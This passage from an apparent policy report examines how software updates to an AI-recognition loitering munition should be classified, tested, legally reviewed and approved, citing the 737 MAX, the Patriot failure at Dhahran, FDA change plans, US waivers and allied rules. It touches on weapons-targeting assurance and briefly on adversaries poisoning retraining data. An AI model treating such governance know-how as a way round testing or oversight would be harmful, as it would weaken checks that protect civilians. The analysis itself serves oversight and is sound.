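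The update needs new tests whether or not it needs senior approval. No operating state has changed, and the main risk is that the model has learned to treat tyres themselves as a sign of a tank. Farmers use old tyres to hold down the plastic sheets over their silage, and carry them on trailers. Suppose the new model flags 30% of these trailers as tanks and still flags 2% of other civilian vehicles. If one civilian vehicle in 200 is such a trailer, the overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.14% (0.995 × 2% + 0.005 × 30%), so a test report that gave only the overall rate would make the update look harmless.

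Testers therefore need pictures of civilian vehicles carrying tyres as well as tanks carrying them. The brigade could load a trailer with tyres and fly a drone over it from several directions, although pictures from a single flight would count as only a few independent trials.

Whether a legal review is needed depends on the result. If the model flags tyre-carrying trailers no more often than the rate assumed for civilian vehicles in the original opinion, the use and the anticipated effects are the same. The lawyer should still see the figures, but a new opinion seems unnecessary. If the model flags 30% of them, the effects have changed for farmers in the valley. The lawyer would then have to review the munition again, and could perhaps restrict it to places without farms until the manufacturer corrects the model.

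So the tyre update needs a retest every time, but needs a legal review or senior approval only if the test results or the terms of the earlier approval require one. Urgency doesn't change this classification, though it limits how much testing the brigade can do before the next attack.

### Five further updates

Other updates are easier to classify from their descriptions. In the table, each decision includes the less demanding ones before it, so an update that needs senior approval also needs tests and a legal review. "Log only" means the programme office records the new version and runs the automated checks that every release gets. Even a trivial change needs these checks because of the directive's rule on testing after the first operational trials.

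| Update | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The battery warning appears at the right charge | Log only | Engineers can trace every function that uses the changed line |
| A "reacquiring" state lets the munition look again for a tank that it has lost | Retest | The weapon has a new state and new transitions |
| A new setting makes the warhead burst above the target | New legal review | Fragments reach people and objects further away |
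| Supply trucks join the target list | New senior approval | The target set differs, and civilians drive similar trucks |
| An order allows a semi-autonomous munition to choose its own vehicles | New senior approval | The weapon becomes autonomous |

The reacquiring state may belong in a different row if trials show the munition switching to a different tank. In the supervised mode, the munition was already allowed to choose a vehicle, so testers mainly have to check that the operator can see the switch and stop it. In the semi-autonomous mode, it would be attacking something no operator had selected, so the programme office would have to remove the behaviour or ask for senior approval. An office should therefore classify an update from its description and again after the tests.

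A lawyer needs to review the warhead setting because it changes the anticipated effects. Effects are not among the directive's five items, so the senior officials might not see the change. They should see it if the brigade wants the new setting to attack crews outside their vehicles, because those crews would be a new target set.

Adding supply trucks to the target list is a larger change than a one-line edit suggests. A tank rarely looks like anything on a farm, but an army and a grain merchant may buy the same truck. The trials against tractors would reveal little about whether the munition confuses military trucks with civilian ones. If the munition had only a semi-autonomous mode, the update would need just the tests and the legal review.

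The last update contains no software, so a log of releases alone would omit it. The decision record also has to cover changes to orders and operating procedures.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In a documented case from civil aviation, Boeing changed one limit in the software of its 737 MAX. The aircraft's engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which affected how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees each time it activated, and it activated only when it detected both a steep angle to the airflow and high g-forces.

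Test flights in 2016 also revealed a handling problem at low speeds. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. The stabiliser's full nose-down travel was slightly less than 5 degrees, so two activations could now use all of it. A single faulty angle sensor could also activate the software.

Boeing had already given the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a safety assessment based on the lower figure. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported in 2020 that Boeing did not submit certification documents detailing the change. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training told the inspector general that they did not. The FAA had earlier said that the change did not trigger another safety assessment because it didn't affect flight at higher cruise speeds, which the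 agency considered the most critical phase.

In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from an angle sensor repeatedly activated MCAS on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. The larger movement contributed to the crashes, but so did MCAS's ability to activate again after the pilots had corrected it, and the pilots' manuals did not explain the system. A full reassessment would have given engineers a reason to examine those problems together. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about the software. A jury acquitted the one pilot who stood trial.

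The comparison with a weapon is imperfect, because MCAS was ordinary code and Boeing made the change before the aircraft entered service. But the munition also has settings that other people's decisions depend on, such as its confidence threshold, the size of its map box and its approach speed. If only new functions needed approval, a fourfold increase in one of these settings would not. And as happened at the FAA, the testers might know about a change that the lawyer and the approving official had never seen.

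A programme office can guard against this by listing in the approval each setting that a tester, lawyer or official relied on, and its value. If an engineer changes the approach speed, the system that manages releases can then notify everyone whose work depended on the old speed. Some notices will be unnecessary, but a lawyer can dismiss one in a minute.

### Small steps

A series of small increases is harder to notice than a single jump from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Suppose the contract allows each update to raise the share of civilian vehicles that the munition wrongly flags by up to one percentage point over the version it replaces. If senior officials approved a model that wrongly flags 2%, and each update adds the full point, the tenth update will wrongly flag 12%. Every update complies with the contract, and nobody has to ask for a new approval.

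In the valley with fifty civilian vehicles for every armoured one, the share of correct proposals would fall from about half to about 14%, even if the tenth update still detected 95% of armoured vehicles.

Let *e*₀ be the approved error rate, *e*ₖ the rate after update *k*, and *d* the permitted increase. The contract in the example requires only that

*e*ₖ ≤ *e*ₖ₋₁ + *d*

so after *n* updates the rate can reach *e*₀ + *nd*. A comparison with the approved baseline requires instead that

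*e*ₖ ≤ *e*₀ + *d*

for every update. With a baseline of 2% and a permitted increase of one point, no version may exceed 3%, and the second update in the example fails.

This can happen even when every engineer is careful. Each update may bring a benefit, such as detecting tanks under tyres, then netting, then straw, and each makes the model slightly more likely to classify an odd shape as a tank. An extra percentage point of error can seem acceptable when the brigade is missing half of its targets, but the officials who accepted a 2% error rate never considered whether to accept ten such increases.

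Comparing successive versions also makes the increase hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, testers need about 3,000 independent pictures of civilian vehicles for each version. With 300 pictures, they would expect six errors from the old model and nine from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But about 80 pictures per version would be enough to detect a rise from 2% to 12%. A programme with a small test budget may therefore find no significant change between successive versions but still be able to detect the total change.

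Small updates can also widen a list of targets. A list that starts with only tanks might gain tracked troop carriers in one update, wheeled carriers in the next, and army lorries in a third. Each list closely resembles the one before it, but the last includes vehicles that look civilian.

The wording of the US rules mostly supports the baseline. The directive compares a modified weapon with the one that officials previously approved. The Coons-Reed bill would extend verification to variants of a weapon that had itself gone through verification. On a strict reading, a variant of a variant would still have to resemble the original, though a supplier could argue that a weapon "treated as verified" is equivalent to a verified one. The directive's rule on testing changes requires tests to ensure that safety features have not degraded, but it does not specify which earlier version testers should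 use for comparison.

To use the baseline, the programme office must keep the approved model, its settings and its test pictures in a form that testers can run years later. Testers also have to try both models on new pictures, because a baseline test with only bare tanks would not show how well either model performs on tanks under netting.

An update can break the error limit and still be better than the model in use. Suppose many civilian vehicles in the valley now carry camouflage netting too, because their owners hope to hide from drones. The approved model, which the brigade is using, wrongly flags 9% of them, and a retrained one flags 5%. The retrained model is over the 3% limit, so it should go to the senior officials, who agreed to 2% under easier conditions and have not been asked about 5%. But it would make little sense to keep using the worse model while they decide. The office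 therefore needs to compare the update with the baseline to decide whether it needs re-approval, and with the current version to decide which is safer to use in the meantime, if either is safe enough.

Only a re-approval should change the baseline. If the software team is allowed to declare each release the new baseline, the permitted error can again grow by a point with every release.

### Changes approved in advance

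Fixed limits also make it possible to approve some updates before anyone has built them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has the most developed system of this kind. A company that sells software for finding tumours on scans, for example, will want to retrain it as new scans arrive. Under a law passed in 2022, the company can submit a predetermined change control plan with the product. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company may make the changes it describes without a new application.

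The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe each intended modification specifically. The plan also needs a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version, including the scores it must reach. The company then assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, compared with the unmodified device. This comparison guards against small changes adding up to a large one. The company should not release a version that misses the required scores. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules and may need a new application.

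A plan for the loitering munition might contain the limits below, in which all numbers are again illustrative.

| Subject | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retraining the same model to recognise armoured vehicles under improvised covers |
| What must stay the same | Target list, map box, operating states and warhead settings |
| Civilian vehicles | The model flags at most 3% overall, and at most 5% of vehicles carrying the new kind of cover |
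| Bare tanks | Detection falls by no more than one point from the approved baseline |
| Operator | At least 7 seconds to stop an attack |
| Release | A named test officer signs, and the new version stays out of use if it misses any limit |
| End of the plan | Six months or ten releases, whichever comes first |

The tyre update would fall within this plan, and the test officer could release it if the trailers passed. Supply trucks and the new warhead setting would fall outside the plan. The separate limit for vehicles with the new cover matters because the results for 30% of the trailers could be wrong while the overall error rate stayed below 3%.

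US rules appear to allow such a plan. A weapon needs no new senior review while it remains within an earlier approval, so the officials could include the planned changes in that approval. Legal review could work similarly under McKee and Colclough's idea of one overarching review with later checks in the theatre. A plan would also satisfy the White House memorandum's rule against unapproved changes by suppliers, provided a government officer signs each release.

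The medical comparison is weaker here because an enemy, unlike a tumour, can study the software and adapt to avoid it. A company can predict reasonably well which scans it will receive next year, but an enemy has a reason to choose a cover that the plan omits. The drafters could use a broader description, such as "anything that hides the outline of a vehicle", but they would then be approving changes whose risks they can't foresee, and the plan would have to rely more on its tests.

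Hospitals can also check their software more easily after a release, because a biopsy or a later scan often shows whether the patient had a tumour. The brigade may never learn what was under the netting, so a bad version could stay in service for months. The limits before release should therefore be stricter than a hospital might need, and the plan should expire sooner.

The FDA is independent of the company that wants to sell the product, but in the Pentagon, the department that wants the munition would also write the plan, run the tests and sign the release. A tester outside the department who keeps the hidden pictures could provide some of that independence. The FDA's weighing of benefit against risk also can't simply be applied to the munition, because a patient who may be harmed by an update may also benefit from it, while a farmer near the front bears the risk of a wrong attack without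 any such benefit.

War also strengthens the case for advance approval. If the FDA takes three months to review a change, doctors can usually keep using the old software and read the scans themselves. A brigade that waits three months may lose soldiers to tanks that its munitions can't detect, or its crews may install an unofficial fix. Approving a narrow plan in advance, with real tests, is safer than waiting.

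An official who signs such a plan is approving models that don't exist yet, so they have to judge the tests instead. To check the tests before the official signs, the programme office can deliberately train a bad model, for example on tanks with tyres but no trailers, and submit it to the test officer as if it were an ordinary update. If the model passes the officer's tests, the plan isn't ready to sign.

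## Retesting and approving updates quickly

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a US Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Software that corrected the fault arrived the next day.

The General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time. After the radar detected an object, the computer used its speed and the time of the last detection to calculate a "range gate", the part of the sky where a Scud should appear next, and ignored everything outside it. The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. The computer converted this count to seconds with only 24 bits of precision, which added an error of less than a ten-millionth of a second per tick. After 100 hours without a restart, or 3.6 million ticks,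 the error had grown to a third of a second. A Scud flies at about five times the speed of sound, so it covers several hundred metres in that time.

| Hours since restart | Error in the calculated time (seconds) | Approximate shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the Scud would be outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

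The office that maintained the software received Israeli data on 11 February showing that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. It released a correction five days later. The correction took ten more days to reach Dhahran because, according to army officials, they had to arrange air and ground transport in wartime. Faster testing could have saved only part of the first five days.

A precise instruction on when to restart the computer could have protected the battery sooner. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Army officials could have worked out from the Israeli data that tracking would fail after about 20 hours, but they assumed that crews did not run their batteries that long. On 21 February the office warned crews about "very long run times" but did not say how many hours was too long.

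A programme office that learns of a dangerous fault should therefore send out a limit on the weapon's use straight away, while engineers work on the update. For the loitering munition, this might be a ban on attacks where farmers store tyres. The update can reach the brigade over a network in minutes, so testing is likely to take a larger share of the total time than it did in 1991.

### Full retesting

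If the manufacturer sends an update every week, and testers repeat the 299 trials without a failure that show a failure rate below 1%, they would need 15,548 trials a year. A range that can run four flights a day could test fewer than five updates a year. Testing each update would take about eleven weeks, and the enemy might have changed its camouflage again by then.

Repeating the full series for each update would also lead testers to reject many good ones. A model that fails in one trial in a thousand is well within the 1% limit, but it has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. If all 52 weekly updates were this good, testers would reject about 13 of them.

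Programmes can run far fewer test flights because most updates leave much of the weapon unchanged and computers can do many of the checks overnight. The Department of Defense's test guidance for the software acquisition route calls for automation "to the maximum extent practicable" and for testing organisations to share and reuse results.

### Regression tests and paired comparison

A regression test repeats earlier tests on a new version to see whether anything that worked has stopped working. For the munition, the set of tests (the regression suite) might contain 20,000 labelled pictures, including every picture on which an earlier version failed. Testers can set an overall error limit and allow no new errors on a short list of critical pictures, such as those of ambulances or tarpaulin-covered tractors.

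The list has to be short. If each of 500 critical pictures has a 0.1% chance of changing from right to wrong, and the chances are independent, about 39% of updates will break the rule. A programme that can't release updates will soon start granting exceptions. As with the original test set, testers need to keep part of the suite secret and should add recent pictures.

Testers can get more from each picture by running the old and new models on the same ones. A picture that both models classify correctly reveals nothing about which is better, and neither does one that both get wrong. Only the disagreements matter. Let *D* be the share of pictures on which exactly one model is wrong, and *d* the smallest rise in the error rate that testers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of independent pictures is roughly

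*n* = 6.2 × *D* / *d*²

Suppose 1.2% of civilian vehicles are wrongly flagged by the new model but not the old one, and 0.2% by the old model but not the new one. The error rate rises by one percentage point, and the models disagree on 1.4% of the vehicles (*D*). Testers need about 870 pictures to detect the rise if they run both models on the same set, or about 3,000 per model if they use separate sets.

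The saving depends on the two models making mostly the same errors, as a lightly retrained model and its predecessor often do. If a supplier replaces the whole model and the new model's errors are unrelated to the old one's, *D* rises to about 4.9%, and testers again need about 3,000 pictures. They can estimate *D* from the first few hundred pictures and then decide how many more to run.

### Simulation with fewer flights

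Stored pictures can't show how the munition flies after the model has chosen a target, so testers also need simulations checked against some live flights. For each update, they might predict the results of 29 trials in the simulator, fly those trials, and investigate discrepancies, such as the drone recognising a vehicle at 260 metres when the simulator predicted 320.

At four flights a day, the 29 trials take just over a week, so the range could almost keep up with weekly updates. A year of weekly updates would need 1,508 flights instead of 15,548. However, 29 trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 10%. The evidence that it is below 1% has to come from simulation. Relying on simulation is reasonable for small changes in light or distance, whose effects the simulator has already predicted well. It is much less reasonable for a new kind of netting, whose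 effects the simulator may get wrong every time.

### Running a new version without authority to fire

A new model can also run in shadow mode, which means it runs alongside the old one during real operations but is not connected to the controls. The ground station feeds both models the pictures from the drones, but only the old model can propose an attack. Testers then compare the two models' outputs.

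Shadow mode tests a model against real netting, mud and smoke, which a test range can only imitate. It also needs little labour. If the drones pass 2,000 vehicles in a day and the two models disagree on 1.5% of them, an analyst has 30 cases to examine. However, the analyst may not always be able to tell what was under the netting, and will not see errors that both models make.

In shadow mode, the new model also doesn't control the drone. If it did, it might turn the camera towards a different vehicle or start the dive later. The pictures at the ground station may also be worse than those on the drone, because the radio link compresses them. Shadow mode is a good test of recognition, but it can't replace flights in which the new model controls a munition with a dummy warhead.

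### Staged release and rollback

After these checks, a programme office can release the update to one company of the brigade before the others. This limits the number of weapons that carry a fault, but it is not a reliable way to find one. If the new version attacks the wrong vehicle 2% of the time, there is a 55% chance that the first 30 attacks include no such error. The first error may also kill someone, so the office should watch for earlier signs of a fault, such as a rise in the number of attacks that operators stop.

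The safest company to start with is one operating in open country with few civilians, but success there provides little evidence about how the update will perform in villages. The office could permit the update in open country while testers finish the trials needed for use in villages. Some of the soldiers who need the new model would then get it sooner, and the office would not approve it for villages until those trials were done.

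Rollback means returning to the previous version. To roll back in a crisis, the ground station must have kept a copy of the old model and its confidence threshold, because the new threshold may not suit the old model. Testers also have to practise the switch. Someone at the brigade needs the authority to order a rollback immediately, perhaps whenever operators stop more than one attack in twenty.

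Rollback has its own drawbacks. The General Accounting Office reported that installing each of the Patriot's six wartime software changes meant shutting a battery down for at least one to two hours, and reversing one would presumably have meant another shutdown. Rolling back the munition's update also restores the old model, which fails to detect tanks under netting. And rollback can't undo a strike, so it is a poor reason to skip testing for faults that could kill someone.

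### Reusing earlier evidence

Testers can reuse an earlier result if engineers show that the update can't affect what the trial measured, and if the brigade will still use the weapon under the trial's conditions. The table applies this rule to a model retrained on netted vehicles.

| Earlier result | What testers can do |
|---|---|
| Spread of the warhead's fragments | Reuse it, since the recognition model can't affect it |
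| Delay of the radio link | Reuse it if the link carries the same data |
| Operator's time to stop an attack | Measure it again, since the model may recognise netted vehicles later in the dive |
| Detection of bare tanks | Run the stored pictures again |
| Share of errors that operators catch | Test operators again if the model makes new kinds of error |
| Resistance to painted patterns | Repeat the attacks on the new model |
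| Accuracy of the simulator | Reuse it for bare vehicles and check it for netting |

The condition about use matters even when the software hasn't changed. Engineers designed the Patriot to protect troops in Europe from aircraft and cruise missiles, and to run for only a few hours before moving. In Saudi Arabia, crews kept it in one place for days and used it against much faster missiles. Short runs would have provided little evidence of its accuracy after 100 hours.

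Pooling trials from different versions can also mislead. Suppose ten weekly versions each complete 29 flights without a failure. If all 290 flights had tested one version, testers could put its failure rate below about 1%. Because the flights were spread over ten versions, that limit applies only to the average failure rate across them. Judged on its own 29 flights, the latest version could still have a failure rate of almost 10%. Testers may count the older flights towards the latest version only if paired comparisons show that it behaves like its predecessors in the conditions that matter.

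A testing organisation that reuses another's result should check which version of the model the other tested. Otherwise, each can assume that the other has run a given trial on the new version when neither has.

### The arguments over speed

Much of the pressure for faster updates comes from Ukraine. The army lawyers McKee and Colclough, writing for the Lieber Institute, describe a persistent cycle there in which each side quickly responds to the other's innovations with its own. They want the United States to change its rules before autonomous weapons become common in such a war. Their article is good evidence of the need for speed, but it gives no typical interval between software versions and doesn't describe how Ukraine's authorities approve them.

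The Pentagon's leaders make the case for speed more bluntly. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, as Basumallik and colleagues quote it, states that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Oliverio (2026) reported in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that in September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command meant to address an acquisition system that lags behind technological change.

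This argument is strongest when the weapon in service has a known fault. If the munition misses half of the netted tanks, every day spent testing the update prolongs the danger to soldiers. An update can also arrive too late to be useful, as when trials take eleven weeks and enemy crews use a cover for only a month.

Basumallik and colleagues object that the strategy appears to value speed above everything else. They contrast it with section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026. When the department imposes security requirements on AI contractors, that section requires it to weigh slower development against the reduction in risks such as data poisoning and tampering by an adversary. They expect that Congress will have to press the department to do this properly.

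Fast updates are particularly vulnerable to data poisoning. An enemy who knows that the manufacturer retrains the model every night on the day's pictures can manipulate those pictures, for instance by parking decoys among farm vehicles. A bad update can also affect every munition in the brigade on the same morning, whereas a bad fuse affects only one.

Approval may also rest on fewer rules than the word suggests. NOTUS reported that the directive on autonomous weapons lacks specific testing protocols for AI, though the department's separate test manual partly fills this gap.

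### Waivers of the senior review

The directive's urgent-need waiver exempts a weapon from examination by senior officials, but not from tests or legal review. Since fiscal 2026, the department has had to tell Congress when it uses the waiver. On 18 December 2025, President Trump signed the act that created this requirement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*.

Section 1061 of the U.S. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon or technology, and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

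The committees therefore learn of a waiver only afterwards. With weekly updates, the brigade could have used four versions of the munition by then, and the law doesn't require the notice to identify any of them. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the department need not report again if a waiver lasts longer than estimated. They recommend regular reports on waivers that have no end date.

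The department's yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons, which it must send to the committees until the end of 2029, also cover weapons with waivers. The fiscal 2026 act added legal reviews to these reports. But according to Basumallik and colleagues, the reports might not include a waiver from an earlier year, so a long waiver could go unreported in later years. The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 doesn't directly address the waiver, and it is unclear whether the waiver would survive the draft's stricter rules.

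An office that requests a waiver for the munition can avoid most of these problems by stating the software version, the missing approvals and an expiry date in the request. A waiver limited to one named version won't cover later updates.

### Legal review nearer the front

McKee and Colclough make three proposals for speeding up the Army's legal reviews, each of which would remove a different part of the delay.

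Under the plan to decentralise initial reviews, a unit's own legal adviser would write a preliminary opinion, perhaps while soldiers are still experimenting with the weapon. The unit could then get legal advice without waiting for headquarters. Final approval would move up the legal chain as the weapon matured, and lower levels would receive more authority during named combat operations. However, the preliminary opinion could become the only one, because the weapon may go through several versions before headquarters reads about the first.

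Under the plan to delegate some categories of review to the theatre of war, headquarters would review the base weapon but not decide on individual modifications. Theatre lawyers would need the test results and someone to explain them, which would be hard to arrange if the engineers work for a company on another continent. Lawyers in two theatres might also reach different conclusions about the same update. Each legal opinion should therefore specify which units it covers, so that a brigade in farmland doesn't rely on an opinion written for a desert.

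The remaining proposal keeps the decision at headquarters, where a streamlined board would set priorities and speed up critical cases with help from AI that screens the requests. This preserves the most independence, since the reviewers don't work for the commander who wants the weapon. Its main weakness is that if the AI classifies a retrained model as routine, a lawyer may examine it too late. The board could have lawyers read a random sample of the low-priority cases and count how many the AI misjudged.

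McKee and Colclough argue that their proposals would preserve the advantages of the present system while letting the Army keep pace. This is plausible for an update that stays within measured limits, because a field lawyer mainly has to compare test results with the earlier opinion. It is less plausible for a new target class, which requires a new legal judgment.

### The alternative test pathway

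US law normally ties operational testing to production. The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* bars a major programme from going beyond low-rate production until it has completed its initial operational tests. This prevents the military from buying hundreds of faulty aircraft before anyone has tried them in realistic conditions. The rule is less useful for software, because a manufacturer can update a thousand munitions years after building them.

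The fiscal 2026 act created an alternative testing pathway for new military capabilities, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*. An analysis in War on the Rocks describes the act as making alternative pathways available to certain software programmes and fast-moving capabilities without guaranteeing them.

Congress is now considering a change to its scope. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would replace a reference to "software and covered hardware" with one to the software acquisition pathways. The U.S. Code defines covered hardware as a commercial or already developed product that contains software bought through these pathways. The change may make little practical difference, since the U.S. Code's *Software acquisition pathways* already cover both software and such hardware. But a programme's eligibility would depend more clearly on how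 the military bought it. The version of the bill that the House released on 8 December 2026 contains a section with the same title.

An alternative pathway could replace the munition's one large trial before production with smaller trials throughout its life. That would suit a model that changes every month, but it would remove a protection if the programme dropped the large trial and treated the automated checks as a full substitute.

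Other proposals would save time by adding test capacity, which is less risky than removing a check. Manufacturers that can book a test range quickly have less need to skip test flights. The House Armed Services Committee proposed a central repository of test facilities and regional test hubs, and the House text of 8 December includes a section on both.

### AI-written code and counter-drone weapons

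Software teams increasingly use AI to write updates. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 encourages this but sets conditions. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical for safety or security. AI-generated code must pass the same checks as code written by people, and teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used.

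The instruction keeps the checks but speeds up the writing of software, so review becomes the slow step. If an AI system produces two hundred changes to the munition's software in a day, the engineer who approves them is in much the same position as an operator who confirms two hundred targets in a row. A programme office could plant faulty changes to measure how many the engineer catches, and use the result to limit the number of changes per day.

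Reading the code also doesn't show what a retrained recognition model has learned. For AI-enabled capabilities, the instruction separately requires the department's components to verify performance before deployment and monitor it afterwards.

Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September on counter-drone weapons goes further by requiring the reviewers themselves to treat delays in handling requests as operational risks, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). Hegseth wrote that the department would not let "self-imposed restrictions" hold up protection against drones. The memorandum mainly concerns the defence of bases and infrastructure in the United States, so it wouldn't apply to the brigade's munition.

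Sharing evidence should save the department some time. A joint task force will keep common hazard assessments and approved safety measures, so that each service doesn't have to start from scratch. For systems that have already passed their tests, the department also plans to cut the time for an "authority to operate", the security approval that lets a system run on its networks, from months to days or weeks. For frequently updated weapons, each shared assessment needs to identify the software version it covers, or a base might rely on an assessment of an older version.

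Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version of the memorandum, dated 5 November, requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. The corrected version also removes a line about a deputy general counsel helping to coordinate a fielding review, and routes completed legal reviews to the general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser.

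Recording delays is sensible because a request that waits in an inbox for three weeks can leave a base undefended. But in the published account, only officials who delay or refuse an update have to report a risk. An official who approves an update that has never flown near civilian aircraft would not have to, which makes approval the easier choice in a doubtful case. The task force could also require officials who approve an update to record which tests are missing and who might be harmed if it fails.

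## Approval rules in other countries and in treaty talks

If the brigade with the loitering munition were British, Australian or French, people with different titles would handle the retrained model. Those countries' governments publish less about the process than the Pentagon does. No government appears to have published a numerical limit on how much a model may change before someone must approve the weapon again.

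### The United Kingdom

In November 2024 the British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive for the ministry and the armed services. It covers all military AI, from office software to weapons, and puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. Each major defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how that organisation applies the principles. Project teams assess the ethical risk of what they are building, and higher risks must be accepted by someone more senior.

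Britain therefore has no close equivalent of the US senior review, with its list of exempt weapons and its fixed group of signatories. The munition's assessed risk would determine how senior its approver had to be. This avoids the US problem of a semi-autonomous weapon missing senior review because of its label. But the team that wants the munition makes the first assessment, and a low risk score keeps the decision close to that team. The 2022 policy also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. As with the equivalent US wording, the programme office would have to turn this phrase into measurable requirements, in units such as seconds and pixels.

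After a change, the most important document is probably the safety case, which British defence used long before it had an AI policy. Defence Standard 00-056 defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for the munition might argue that it is safe over open farmland by day because the model wrongly flags at most 2% of civilian vehicles and operators stop nine in ten wrong attacks. If the model is retrained, the safety case loses its evidence for the 2%, and perhaps for the nine in ten, so its owner has to repair the argument or withdraw it. Under JSP 936, teams are also expected to continue their assurance work throughout the system's life.

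Safety cases can miss hazards that modifications introduce. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) traced the danger to a hot-air duct in the original aircraft and two later modifications, an extension of the hot-air system around 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment around 1989. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case between 2001 and 2005 that should have found the hazard. Haddon-Cave concluded that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years. People could make the same assumption about a munition after two hundred successful attacks, and each update to it may look harmless.

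### Australia

Australia described its approach in a 2019 working paper for the UN talks, *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The paper treats human control as the sum of many decisions: the legal framework, design, testing, legal review, acceptance into service, training, the orders for a particular operation, and an evaluation afterwards. The chiefs of the armed services normally accept new equipment into service.

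If every layer works as intended, an operator with seven seconds to act does not have to make up for a badly chosen training set. The weakness appears after an update, because the layers depend on one another. If the manufacturer retrains the munition's model and the testers pass it, the crews' training still covers the old model's mistakes, and the commander's standing orders are still based on the old error rate. Somebody has to notify the crews and the commander, but the paper does not assign that job to a named official. Australia's 2024 guide on legal review partly fills this gap by extending review to weapons already in service.

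The Australian method for ethical AI mentioned earlier proposes that contractors on projects with high ethical or legal risk write a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan. The plan sets out how the contractor will meet its legal and ethical obligations and supply evidence for reviews. If included in a contract, it could require the contractor to reassess the risks at every retraining. However, the method was a research report and was not itself binding.

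### France and the Netherlands

France's Defence Ethics Committee, an advisory body of military and civilian members set up by the armed forces minister, issued an opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons in April 2021. It rejected fully autonomous weapons, which it defined partly by their ability to change their own operating rules beyond a set framework of use. It accepted lethal weapons with some autonomous functions if commanders define the tasks and limits.

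Under that opinion, a munition that adjusted to the evening light within fixed bounds might be acceptable, but one that learned on its own to attack a new class of vehicle would not. The opinion gives much less guidance to an official who receives a retrained model from the factory, because engineers made that change rather than the weapon itself. Such an update would go through the ordinary process, in which the French procurement agency checks that equipment meets its specification. France has not published a threshold for when a new model needs a new decision.

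In the Netherlands, a legal opinion can set a date for another review. Parliament also follows large purchases in stages, from the statement of need to the choice of supplier, and can question the minister at each stage. But projects come before parliament because they are expensive, and retraining a model may cost too little to qualify. The minister would therefore probably never write to parliament about the change most likely to alter whom the munition attacks.

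### NATO

NATO leaves weapons approval to its members. Its 2021 AI strategy set out six principles, among them traceability and "governability", which includes the ability to switch a system off. In 2022 the allies created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board and asked it to develop a certification standard for responsible AI. The revised 2024 strategy called for a shared network of testing facilities. No public version of the standard appears to specify what happens to a certificate when the supplier retrains the model.

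NATO's AOP-52, guidance from the late 2000s on the safety of software in munitions, comes closer to a working procedure. It takes engineers through hazard analysis, design, testing and the control of changes. It suits the corrected battery warning much better than a retrained recognition model. Two allies that buy the same munition could therefore agree on how to check its fuse but disagree on whether a newly retrained model needs new trials.

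### China, Russia and Israel

China has the most explicit position on weapons that change. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it listed five characteristics of the weapons that concerned it: they are lethal, they act without human control for the whole task, nobody can stop them once they start, their effects are indiscriminate, and they evolve. China used "evolve" to mean that a weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond human expectations. In a second paper, in 2022, China called weapons with these characteristics unacceptable and others acceptable if people can suspend them at any time and they comply with the law of war.

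On the usual reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China gives up little by taking this position. A munition that learned unpredictably but kept an abort button would fall outside the definition. It is also harder to check a weapon against "human expectations" than against the French framework of use, which people can write down before they use the weapon. Like the French opinion, the Chinese criterion concerns weapons that change themselves, so it does not cover a model that engineers retrain and deploy.

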